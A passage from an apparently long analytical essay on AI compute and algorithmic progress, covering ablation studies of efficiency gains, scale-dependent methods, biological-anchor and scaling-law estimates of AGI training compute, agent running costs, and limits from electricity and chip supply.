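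They also assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. They say this may be wrong and that they had too little data to test it. If it is wrong, there is no single rate to estimate, which is a bigger problem than a wide margin of error.

### Testing the changes one at a time

A group led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested that assumption with new training runs in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The group tried to explain the total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold that Ho's 2024 study had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

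The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component to measure its contribution. On a small transformer, they varied five things, including the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) and normalization (a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a convenient range). For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach the same loss. Common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. The optimizer and normalization helped most, but each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

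The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing an older network design with the transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the team measured 7.9-fold when it made all the changes together. Two refinements that fix the same weakness can't each save the full amount, so the combined gain from many published improvements may be much smaller than the product of their individual gains.

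Three other changes were hard to test at this size, so the team used estimates from earlier research: about 2-fold for splitting a network into experts (a mixture-of-experts design), 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for tokenizers. Combined with the changes the team had tested, these came to about 76-fold. Ho's study had estimated a total 290 times as large.

Their next experiments explained much of the gap. The team trained models of various sizes, both transformers and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the kind of recurrent network that dominated language modelling before transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The team then compared a modern transformer with one that lacked four refinements made after 2017, and the difference between the two hardly changed with size.

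They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model's training budget in 2023. They also calculated how much laboratories gained by switching from the Kaplan team's advice on model size to the Chinchilla recipe, which trains smaller models on more text.

| Change | Saving at 2023 compute | Share of the total (by logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
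| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the efficiency gain in this reconstruction. The reconstruction still falls short of Ho's 22,000-fold total by a factor of about 6.5. Better data, tokenizers or many small improvements that nobody tested could explain the gap. Even if small improvements explained all of it, the two large changes would make up 72% of the total gain.

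The weakest part of the argument is the extrapolation. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters. At Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters, training it takes about 10¹⁷ operations, so the curves had to be extended more than 100,000-fold. A small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would therefore make a large difference. The same team's abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML gives the total as 6,930 instead of 3,360, though the share due to scale-dependent changes is still close to 90%. The two changes also still accounted for most of the gain when the team varied the gap between the slopes by 25% in either direction.

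The comparison may also underrate the LSTM, because laboratories have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while hardly anyone has studied how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach's team concede that much more careful tuning might narrow the gap. The Chinchilla figure assumes that developers had been following the earlier recipe, but this is unclear for many models. That gain is also an unusual sort of invention, since it came from correcting a mistake in the recipe.

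### Savings that grow with scale

A method is scale-dependent if its advantage over older methods grows with the amount of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies the term to methods that lower pretraining loss by more, relative to earlier ones, in larger training runs. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of

f(C) = (C / 10¹⁹)^(1/4)

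where C is the compute that the old method would need for the same result. The numbers are invented.

| Old method needs (FLOP) | Saving | New method needs (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.32× (a loss) | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10¹⁹ | 1× (none) | 10¹⁹ |
| 10²¹ | 3.2× | 3.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 10²³ | 10× | 10²² |
| 10²⁵ | 32× | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| 10²⁷ | 100× | 10²⁵ |

A researcher who tried this method at 10¹⁷ operations would reject it, and one who tried it at 10¹⁹ would see no reason to switch. But a laboratory that tried the same method on a run of 10²⁷ operations would have an efficiency breakthrough.

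This helps settle whether the transformer was an efficiency breakthrough. By Gundlach's extrapolation, it was about 77 times as compute-efficient as the LSTM at the compute levels of 2017. Ho's 2024 study estimated a 60-fold gain, and another group estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain at around 10¹⁹ operations. All of these are below the threshold of 100, but at 2023 compute levels the gain was 352-fold. The transformer was therefore a large but not extraordinary improvement when it appeared, and it became a breakthrough over the following years as laboratories built bigger models.

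The transformer's advantage plausibly grows as models get larger because the LSTM, unlike the transformer, had to compress everything it had read into a memory of fixed size. That limit matters less in a very small model, which can't do much with distant words anyway. Gundlach's experiments measure the gap but don't show why it grows.

Scale-dependence also makes the yearly rate of algorithmic progress depend on the baseline. Suppose a laboratory keeps using the same mixture-of-experts transformer without improving it, but uses more compute each year in line with the past trend. Gundlach's team calculate that the model's efficiency relative to an LSTM would still rise by about 63% a year, while its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer would stay at about 2-fold. Someone using the LSTM as a baseline could therefore report rapid algorithmic progress even though the laboratory's algorithm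 had not changed.

Davidson's company faces a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose it also trains a model with its 2026 methods but only 2025's compute, and finds that the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match it. The new methods then reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 at the old scale and 3.3 at the new one. The tenfold gain in effective compute is therefore 3 × 2.5 × 1.33. The factor of 1.33 comes from combining better methods with more compute, so crediting it to either one is arbitrary. Davidson expects the distortion to be small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much. It is far more serious for estimates that compare today's models with networks from 2012.

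### Progress since the transformer

Gundlach's team identified two leaps, the larger in 2017 and the other by 2022. Progress since 2022 looks more gradual, and some of the evidence from this period conflicts with the team's conclusion that gains at small scale are modest.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year on average. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch to transformers can't explain this. It was also tiny by current standards, so the gain doesn't depend on giant training runs. Part of the discrepancy with the Gundlach team's results may arise because training time can fall without any reduction in operations. Gundlach's team give the example of FlashAttention, which makes transformers run faster without reducing their arithmetic. Their study also stopped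 at 2023 and tested no changes to the training data.

Data may be the most important omission. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one published training recipe and one public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations of recipes and collections, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different collections aren't comparable. With 10¹⁹ operations, newer data had improved efficiency 12-fold and newer model recipes 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

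These results support the view that algorithms improve in small, steady steps. The collections improved through wider crawls, better extraction of text from web pages, and better filtering. The 12-fold gain over six years averages about 1.5-fold a year. But Patel and Han could test only published methods, and their models were very small. Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether unpublished methods follow the same pattern.

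The largest single change since 2019 was probably training models to reason at length. According to Gundlach and colleagues, researchers at Epoch AI equated the move from conventional to reasoning models with about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Ho's benchmark scale gives a somewhat larger figure. GPT-4o scores 1.77 on it and o1 scores 2.28, a gap that would take 13 to 70 times the pretraining compute to close, depending on which Llama family is used to estimate k. Against these estimates, the range of 50 to 1,000 times that Llama 3.1 implies on the newer index looks too high, since that family benefits unusually little from added compute. Averaged over many benchmarks, reasoning was a big step but probably not an efficiency breakthrough, though it may have passed the threshold in mathematics.

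Results can also jump when methods improve only in small steps. If gw is right that a backlog of "mundane" human research explains the steep fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026, dozens of small improvements reached the public all at once.

### Less compute than outsiders assumed

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed how much compute its models had used. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. IT之家 reports that these include some that advanced the frontier, and that many used far less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, also stayed under 10²⁶. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, implies that strong Claude models from 2026 used less than a fifth as much compute as Grok 4.

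Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same disclosure in a separate statement. He said outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute, and that many recent gains came from better algorithms and not only from more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he admits he can't see their figures. Kaplan and McCandlish led the 2020 study that did much to persuade laboratories to build larger models, so neither has a history of playing down the importance of scale.

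The disclosure covers only "most" models, and it leaves out the ones that matter most to the scale-up view. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), writes that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He guesses that the first version of Fable 5 used around 3 × 10²⁶. According to a clarification relayed in the same discussion, Anthropic's totals include reinforcement learning.

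The larger models can also make the smaller ones look more efficient than they are. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 learned partly from the outputs of a bigger Mythos model. If so, most of the computation that produced its abilities happened outside its own training run. Ho's team excluded distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs, from their estimate for this reason. The totals also omit failed runs and experiments, and McCandlish stresses that research still depends on plenty of compute.

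Even if Kaplan is right about the importance of algorithms, his figures don't show how large the individual steps were. Anthropic could have made its gains through a hundred refinements or through two ideas that it has kept secret. Secrecy makes this hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research, notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it wanted to withhold anything that might help other developers move faster.

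### Small steps, rare leaps and large computers

Most algorithmic research produces small improvements, as the scale-up view holds. Most of the changes that Gundlach's team tested cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and public training data improved modestly each year. But if the team's extrapolation is even roughly right, most of the gain between 2012 and 2023 did not come from small improvements. A forecaster in 2016 who expected only further refinements of the LSTM would have missed the most important change, the switch to the transformer.

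The record gives more support to the claim that no efficiency breakthrough will reach AGI first. No method on Gundlach's list improved efficiency a hundredfold when it first appeared, and the transformer reached that gain only after several years of growing budgets. One change of that size occurred in eleven years, which suggests that such changes are rare. If they arrived at random at that rate, the chance of another within five years would be about 37%. However, a rate based on one event could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and the estimate assumes that research continues at its past pace. Forethought considers the influence of scale-dependent methods only weak evidence against projecting past algorithmic progress into the future.

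A scale-dependent leap would also be unlikely to make the first AGI small. Suppose AGI would take 10³¹ operations with current methods, an illustrative number, and someone discovers the invented method in the table. At that size, the method cuts the compute needed by a factor of a thousand, to 10²⁸ operations, but that run is still 20 times the size of Grok 4's. The discovery would be very valuable to a company with an enormous computer but useless to a hobbyist working at 10¹⁹ operations. Small improvements that help equally at every scale don't favour large laboratories in this way, but they don't let a small competitor overtake them either. In both cases, the company with the most compute stays ahead if it has access to the same methods.

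Critics of this reasoning can reply that the pattern reflects which algorithms laboratories looked for. Laboratories were building ever larger models, so they kept the methods that worked at large scale and had little reason to pursue ideas that helped only small models. With a fixed budget, they might have discovered different algorithms. On this view, the history of scaling doesn't show that efficient AGI on modest hardware is unlikely.

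In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team found that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances. Ideas that take a lot of compute to test will naturally come from researchers who have it. The improvements on models of GPT-2's level also show that large efficiency gains are possible at small scale.

But many people have been looking for methods that work on a few chips. University researchers have good reason to, since they rarely have access to giant computers. Gundlach's team note that many of the changes they tested were first explored in papers that used models only slightly larger than their own. That search produced many useful refinements but, as far as the published record goes, no replacement for the transformer.

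Someone outside the largest laboratories, with a single good graphics chip, could notice the next leap like the transformer, although getting the full benefit would take a far larger computer. The transformer already cut the computation needed by a factor of 20 to 50 at around 10¹⁹ operations, which a chip running at 10¹⁴ operations per second can perform in about 28 hours.

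## How large and expensive the first system would be

A researcher can find a better method using one chip, but turning that method into AGI will probably cost far more. How much more depends on whether one counts only the final training run, which produces the finished model, or also the research behind it, including failed experiments, and the computing needed to run the model for users.

### What laboratories pay now

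The final training run is the easiest part to price. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide the number of operations in the run by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiply by the hourly rent. They assume chips with a top speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which reach 15% to 35% of that speed in pretraining and rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 25% and $2, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $225 million, and the full ranges give costs from $120 million to $560 million. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would cost about $1.1 billion, and probably more, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does.

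A research programme costs several times as much as the final training runs it leads to. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only 9.6% going to the final runs for models it released. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that were never released. Final runs accounted for 12.3% of this spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. Their share of computing operations would be higher than their share of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

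Spending has grown since then. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the total compute bill for the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%. That implies a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion, more than half of it from the third quarter.

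A research budget can grow without the final training run getting larger. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but GPT-5 broke that pattern and used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI.

The cost of running a model varies most. In 2025, having an AI agent do programming work that would take a person an hour cost from 40 cents to $350, depending on the model and the difficulty of the task.

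The scale-up view predicts that the first AGI will be a very large system, which would require a large final training run. If a company spent $20 billion on experiments and discovered a way to train AGI for $10 million, the first AGI would be small and the prediction would be wrong. High running costs would not make the prediction correct either, since even a small model is expensive to run if it reasons for days.

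### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, drafted the best-known estimate of how much compute such a system would take. Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, a concept close but not identical to AGI. It means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra treated compute as the main bottleneck, and estimated how many operations training would take with 2020 methods and then when somebody could afford them.

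The central calculation starts from the brain:

1. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. Cotra assumed that a machine would be ten times less efficient and used 10¹⁶.
2. Judging by existing networks, a model that runs at that speed would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, some 1,700 times as many as GPT-3.
3. The scaling laws of the time implied, very roughly, one training example per parameter.
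4. Each example lasts as long as the model must run before it finds out how well it did. Cotra called this the effective horizon. It is under a second when a model predicts the next word, and could be months for a model that learns to run a company.

Multiplying these together gives

training compute ≈ 10¹⁶ × 3 × 10¹⁴ × horizon in seconds

A horizon of 30 seconds gives about 10³² operations, eight hours gives 10³⁵, and a year gives 10³⁸. Cotra did not know which horizon applied, so she split her probability among three ranges of horizons and three other anchors.

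| Anchor | What it assumes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Training takes about what a brain computes while growing up, starting from 10²⁴ operations | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same network, with 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network, with 12 days to 32 years per example | 15% |
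| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes (about 750 million) and a very long horizon | 10% |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computation in animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations | 10% |

The evolution figure comes from assuming that all animals together performed 10²⁵ operations per second, mostly in tiny worms, for 10¹⁶ seconds. The remaining 10% covered the possibility that every anchor was too low. The middle of the combined distribution was around 10³⁵ operations, about 300 billion times what GPT-3 took.

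Cotra then projected what a developer could afford. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years up to 1% of American GDP. From these assumptions, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

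Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach because he saw no reason why a machine built on different principles should need anything like the brain's computation, and he expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant. nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two parameters. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, thought it overconfident because it used fixed values for trends that were themselves uncertain. Holden Karnofsky, then Cotra's colleague, accepted most of the criticisms he had heard, but in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he defended the method as a way of setting limits on the date.

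nostalgebraist's complaint has held up best. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model, and based it mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a later check by John Crox, who compared the expected growth in effective compute, 3.6-fold a year, with Epoch AI's estimate of what happened, 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold. At 3.6-fold a year, effective compute takes 22 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude. At 10.7-fold it takes under 12. When Crox put the measured rates into a 2023 version of the model by Tom Davidson, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

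In 2022, Cotra had already moved her own median to 2040, partly because she had come to think that training with short horizons might be enough. In January 2026, by then at METR, she published forecasts for the year. Within weeks, she called her software engineering forecasts "much too conservative" in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*.

Correcting the growth rate makes the date plausible again, but the compute estimate itself now looks doubtful. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, a system that required 10³⁵ operations with 2020 methods would require about 1.4 × 10³² today, which would cost some $300 trillion at the prices above. At the sixfold rate from Ho's team, it would still cost about $5 trillion. The short-horizon estimate of 10³² operations with 2020 methods would cost between $5 billion and $300 billion, depending on which rate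 is used, and a company or a large country might conceivably pay that.

Experience since 2020 favours the short horizon. Cotra's horizon is how long a model runs for each piece of feedback in training. Today's models get most of their training from predicting one token at a time, with RL on longer tasks added afterwards, yet they can complete software tasks that take people many hours. At least in software, then, long tasks have not needed equally long training examples. Astral Codex Ten considers the short horizon ruled out because models can already do tasks that take people a few seconds and are still not AGI, but this confuses Cotra's horizon with METR's, which is how long a task a model can complete.

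### Extrapolating from scaling laws

The alternative is to extrapolate from the performance of existing models instead of from biology. Boaz Barak did this in 2022 with a large collection of language tasks, on which scores rose by only a few points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Allowing for the reliability and memory a real job requires, he guessed that a system able to replace many office workers would need at least 10 trillion to 100 trillion parameters. If training data grew in proportion, training would cost $50 billion for the smaller model and $5 trillion for the larger. Running the smaller model would cost $100 to $1,000 an hour, and the larger ten times that. He thought that a model costing more than $100 billion to train might never be built.

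Barak's estimate predates reasoning models, which reached high scores without anything like the growth in size that the trend required.

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a more principled extrapolation in 2023. They asked how much compute it would take to make a model's writing indistinguishable from a person's. Imagine a perfect judge who knows the true probability of every next word in human writing. Each token that a person writes gives this judge, on average, an amount of evidence against the model equal to the model's reducible loss. For odds of ten to one, the evidence must add up to ln 10, or about 2.3. A model can therefore pass for human over k tokens if

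reducible loss < 2.3 / k

With the corrected constants for Hoffmann's formula, this gives the following requirements.

| Length of text | Reducible loss needed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.023 | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.0023 | 10³⁴ |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.00023 | 5 × 10³⁹ |

The answer is extremely sensitive to the inputs. Making the text ten times longer multiplies the compute by about 400,000, and using Hoffmann's original constants instead of the corrected ones raises the middle row from 10³⁴ to 10³⁷. The calculation also assumes that the curve continues for ten orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, that methods stay as they were in 2022, and that there is enough text, although the middle row would need about 400 times as many tokens as the whole indexed web contains.

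The estimate works better as an upper limit, because imitating people perfectly is much harder than doing their work. For example, a model can write an excellent proof that any judge could tell wasn't written by a mathematician. But an upper limit of 10³⁴ operations is too high to help much in predicting whether AGI will take 10²⁶ or 10³⁰.

### What the brain comparison shows

An estimate based on the human brain is far lower. A 30-year-old has lived for about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so if the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, it has performed about 10²⁴ by that age. That is three times the training compute of GPT-3 and one five-hundredth of Grok 4's. The brain's speed is uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how much of the activity at each synapse matters for thinking. Joseph Carlsmith, who reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy in 2020, treated 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second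 as a plausible range. Even at the top of that range, the total over 30 years is about 10²⁶ operations, a fifth of Grok 4's training compute.

People also learn from much less text. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 440 million tokens in 30 years. DeepSeek trained V4 on 75,000 times as many. On these figures, the brain performs nearly 8,000 times as many operations per token of language as DeepSeek's training did. People may therefore need fewer examples partly because their brains do more computation on each experience, although much of that computation is for seeing and moving. Kim's team also used more compute to make up for having less text, but this reduced the text needed by a factor of only about five.

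Sight and touch give people a great deal of information that a text model never receives, so a count of words exaggerates the gap. These senses can't explain the whole gap, because people blind from birth learn to speak and reason well. A 30-year-old is usually competent in one or two professions, while AGI has to cover the whole range, but a hundred separate careers would still add up to only about 10²⁶ operations.

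Evolution could pass on only what fits in the genome, which limits the common reply that it did much of the training before birth. If all of evolution's computation counts, a person took 10⁴¹ operations to produce, and today's training looks remarkably small by comparison. But the genome's three billion base pairs, at two bits each, hold only 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. Byrnes allows up to 12 gigabytes for what an adult has learned. The genome is therefore too small to hold most of an adult's knowledge, but it has ample room for a learning algorithm, a layout for the brain and a set of drives that direct a child's attention.

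So evolution is more like a laboratory's research programme, and childhood is more like the final training run. A laboratory that found an equally good learning algorithm might need only 10²⁴ operations to train a system with it, which would cost about $2 million at the prices above if the algorithm ran well on ordinary chips. The comparison shows that such efficiency is physically possible. It doesn't show how hard the algorithm is to find, and evolution's search took a very long time.

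### Why the first success may be costly to run

When a model can only just do a task, most of its attempts fail. Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues proposed dividing the cost of one attempt by its chance of success, a measure that METR (2026) includes in a review of ways to compare agents. If an attempt costs $50 and works once in a hundred tries, a success costs $5,000 on average, plus the cost of identifying which attempt worked. If a later model costs the same per attempt and works half the time, the $5,000 falls to $100.

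Longer reasoning raises the cost of each attempt, and running a team of agents multiplies that cost. Barak notes that AlphaCode, an early programming system from DeepMind, generated millions of candidate programs and kept ten.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a 2025 METR chart to calculate what agents cost per hour of human work replaced. A human software engineer cost $120 an hour. At their cheapest task lengths, the agents cost between 40 cents (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 (o3) an hour. Near the limit of its ability, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 on tasks that it failed half the time. Ord suspects that the prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high, but hourly costs also rise with task length for other companies' models. He expects practical use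 to lag increasingly far behind what agents can do when cost is ignored.

METR (2026) measured more directly when AI agents cost more than people, using the task of speeding up the training of a small language model. It defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which agents and people achieve the same improvement, and estimated it at $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. The agents found most of their gains early and then mainly adjusted settings, while people kept finding improvements at a steady rate of about 1% per 16 hours of work. In most agent runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost, and running the agent itself made up the rest.

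These horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human work. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR thinks it has probably underestimated the human effort, because it left out background thinking and the research that contributors drew on. If so, the agents were better value than METR's headline estimates imply.

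Once agents beat people at every budget, there is no crossing point left to measure. A system could qualify as AGI well before then, because the definition depends on what the system can do, not its cost. The first AGI might therefore cost more than the people whose work it can do.

### How fast the price falls

If the first AGI cost more to run than a human worker, it would probably not stay that expensive for long. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50-fold. A separate study by Hans Gundlach's group estimated 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At the Gundlach group's rates, the price of an AGI that cost $10,000 an hour would fall to $120 an hour, Ord's figure for an engineer, in two to three years. The price of real work may fall more slowly,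 because developers can tune small models to score highly on well-known benchmarks.

Distillation is one of the main reasons for the fall. A small model that trains on a larger one's correct solutions avoids the expense of discovering them itself. When DeepSeek released R1, it showed that reinforcement learning alone brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 47% on the AIME mathematics competition, while training the same model on R1's solutions brought it to 72.6%. A distilled 14-billion-parameter model scored 69.7%, about as well as R1-Zero, which has nearly 50 times as many parameters.

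Competitors can do this as well. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. Part of that advantage comes from distillation. Followers also save money by copying techniques that others have shown to work and skipping many failed experiments.

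Better hardware lowers the price further. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over the past year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work. Developers also make models more efficient. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 does similar work to its predecessor in 26% fewer steps, and Tom's Hardware reports that Opus 5.5, released about two months later, cut the cost per task by another 40%.

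METR quotes the Gundlach group's conclusion that frontier performance keeps getting more expensive even as any fixed level of performance becomes cheap. Someone who waits two years can have today's best model for very little money, but the first AGI will by definition be at the frontier when it appears.

### Would the first AGI have to be large?

The first AGI might not be the largest model trained up to that point, because a laboratory can spend less on training a model if it spends more on running it. Suppose one model costs $200 million to train and $10,000 per task to run, while another costs $2 billion to train and $100 per task to run. The larger model is cheaper overall only after about 180,000 tasks. A company that wants to serve millions of customers would do better to train the larger one, but a company that wants to show that AGI is possible could do it sooner by training the smaller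 one and accepting very high running costs. In that case, the first AGI would be cheap to train by the standards of the time, and its successors might be larger.

This works only if extra running time can make up for what the smaller model lacks, and it often can't when no program can check the work. METR's review also cites a study by Jessica McFadyen and colleagues, who found that newer models improved mainly by completing more tasks, more reliably, and less by using fewer tokens. AGI has to be reliable across the whole range of work, so a small model that is enormously expensive to run is less likely to be the first AGI.

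The first AGI will therefore still probably come from a large final training run, but that run may use between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ operations rather than the 10³⁵ of Cotra's central estimate. At the prices above, it would cost $225 million to $22 billion, and the research programme would cost several times more. If AGI needed only 10²⁶ operations, its final run would be smaller than Grok 4's, and the prediction of an unusually large system would be wrong even though a very rich company had built it.

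## Whether chips, power and money can keep growing

Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest final training runs has grown about fivefold a year in recent years, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives the same figure as an average since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs would reach 10²⁸ operations less than two years after Grok 4's release in July 2025.

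The computation used in the largest training runs may no longer be growing fivefold a year. At that rate, starting from Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ operations by December 2026, but nobody has reported a run close to that size, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used far less. Laboratories keep these figures secret, so a much larger run may well exist, but growth could also have slowed in 2025 without outsiders noticing.

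### More chips, faster chips, longer runs

Epoch AI estimates that the time frontier models spend in training has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. In a 2024 forecast, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, it assumed that new chips would get 44% faster each year. Dividing both out of the fivefold total leaves a factor of about 2.5 for the number of chips:

2.5 × 1.44 × 1.4 ≈ 5

Adding chips therefore accounts for a little over half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and it is also the expensive part. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar has risen only 1.49-fold a year.

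Runs can't go on getting longer. A run keeps the methods, and usually the chips, that it started with, so a competitor who starts later has better ones. Suppose chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g. A run of length T that must finish on a given date then achieves an amount proportional to

T · e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g. If methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.49-fold, g is about 1.5 and the best length is eight months. Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027. After that, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year unless laboratories added chips faster.

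### Electricity

In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, and that electricity would be the first physical constraint to limit larger runs. It started from Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 needs about 1,700 watts, including its share of the cooling and networking, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI assumed that chips would be four times as energy-efficient, that less precise arithmetic would double efficiency again, and that the run would last three times as long. With these adjustments, the run would need about 200 times as much power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

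American power stations produced 477 gigawatts on average in 2023, so the country could supply 6 gigawatts. Delivering that much to a single site is harder, since even an aluminium smelter rarely uses much more than one gigawatt. Companies can build gas or solar plants in under two years, but a new transmission line takes about ten years, and the average wait to connect a new power plant to the American grid had reached five years. A laboratory can avoid some of this by generating power on site or by splitting a training run between several sites.

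Construction has gone faster than the forecast required. Epoch AI expected campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and the largest were already approaching one gigawatt in 2026. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At a quarter of its top speed, it could perform about 9 × 10²⁷ operations in nine months. That is almost the top of the range that seems plausible for the first AGI, so one existing site could nearly reach it if the owner used the site for nothing else.

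Estimates for 2030 have gradually risen. In April 2025, Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI reports that its later work with the research institute EPRI puts the largest training runs at 4 to 16 gigawatts. For comparison, Epoch AI used 5 gigawatts as its baseline for all AI data centres in the United States.

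### Chips and memory

An AI processor sits idle while it waits for data, so manufacturers mount stacks of very fast memory beside it. In 2024 the bottlenecks were making that memory and packaging it with the processor. Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips produced to grow by 30% to 100% a year. With chips also getting 44% faster each year, the computing power sold would grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, within that range. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom alone shipped chips equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, about as many as analysts had expected Nvidia to ship in all of 2024.

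A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents. The largest number at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that pace it would reach 20 million early in 2029. Meta's Hyperion is due to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which suggests somewhat slower growth and a date around 2030.

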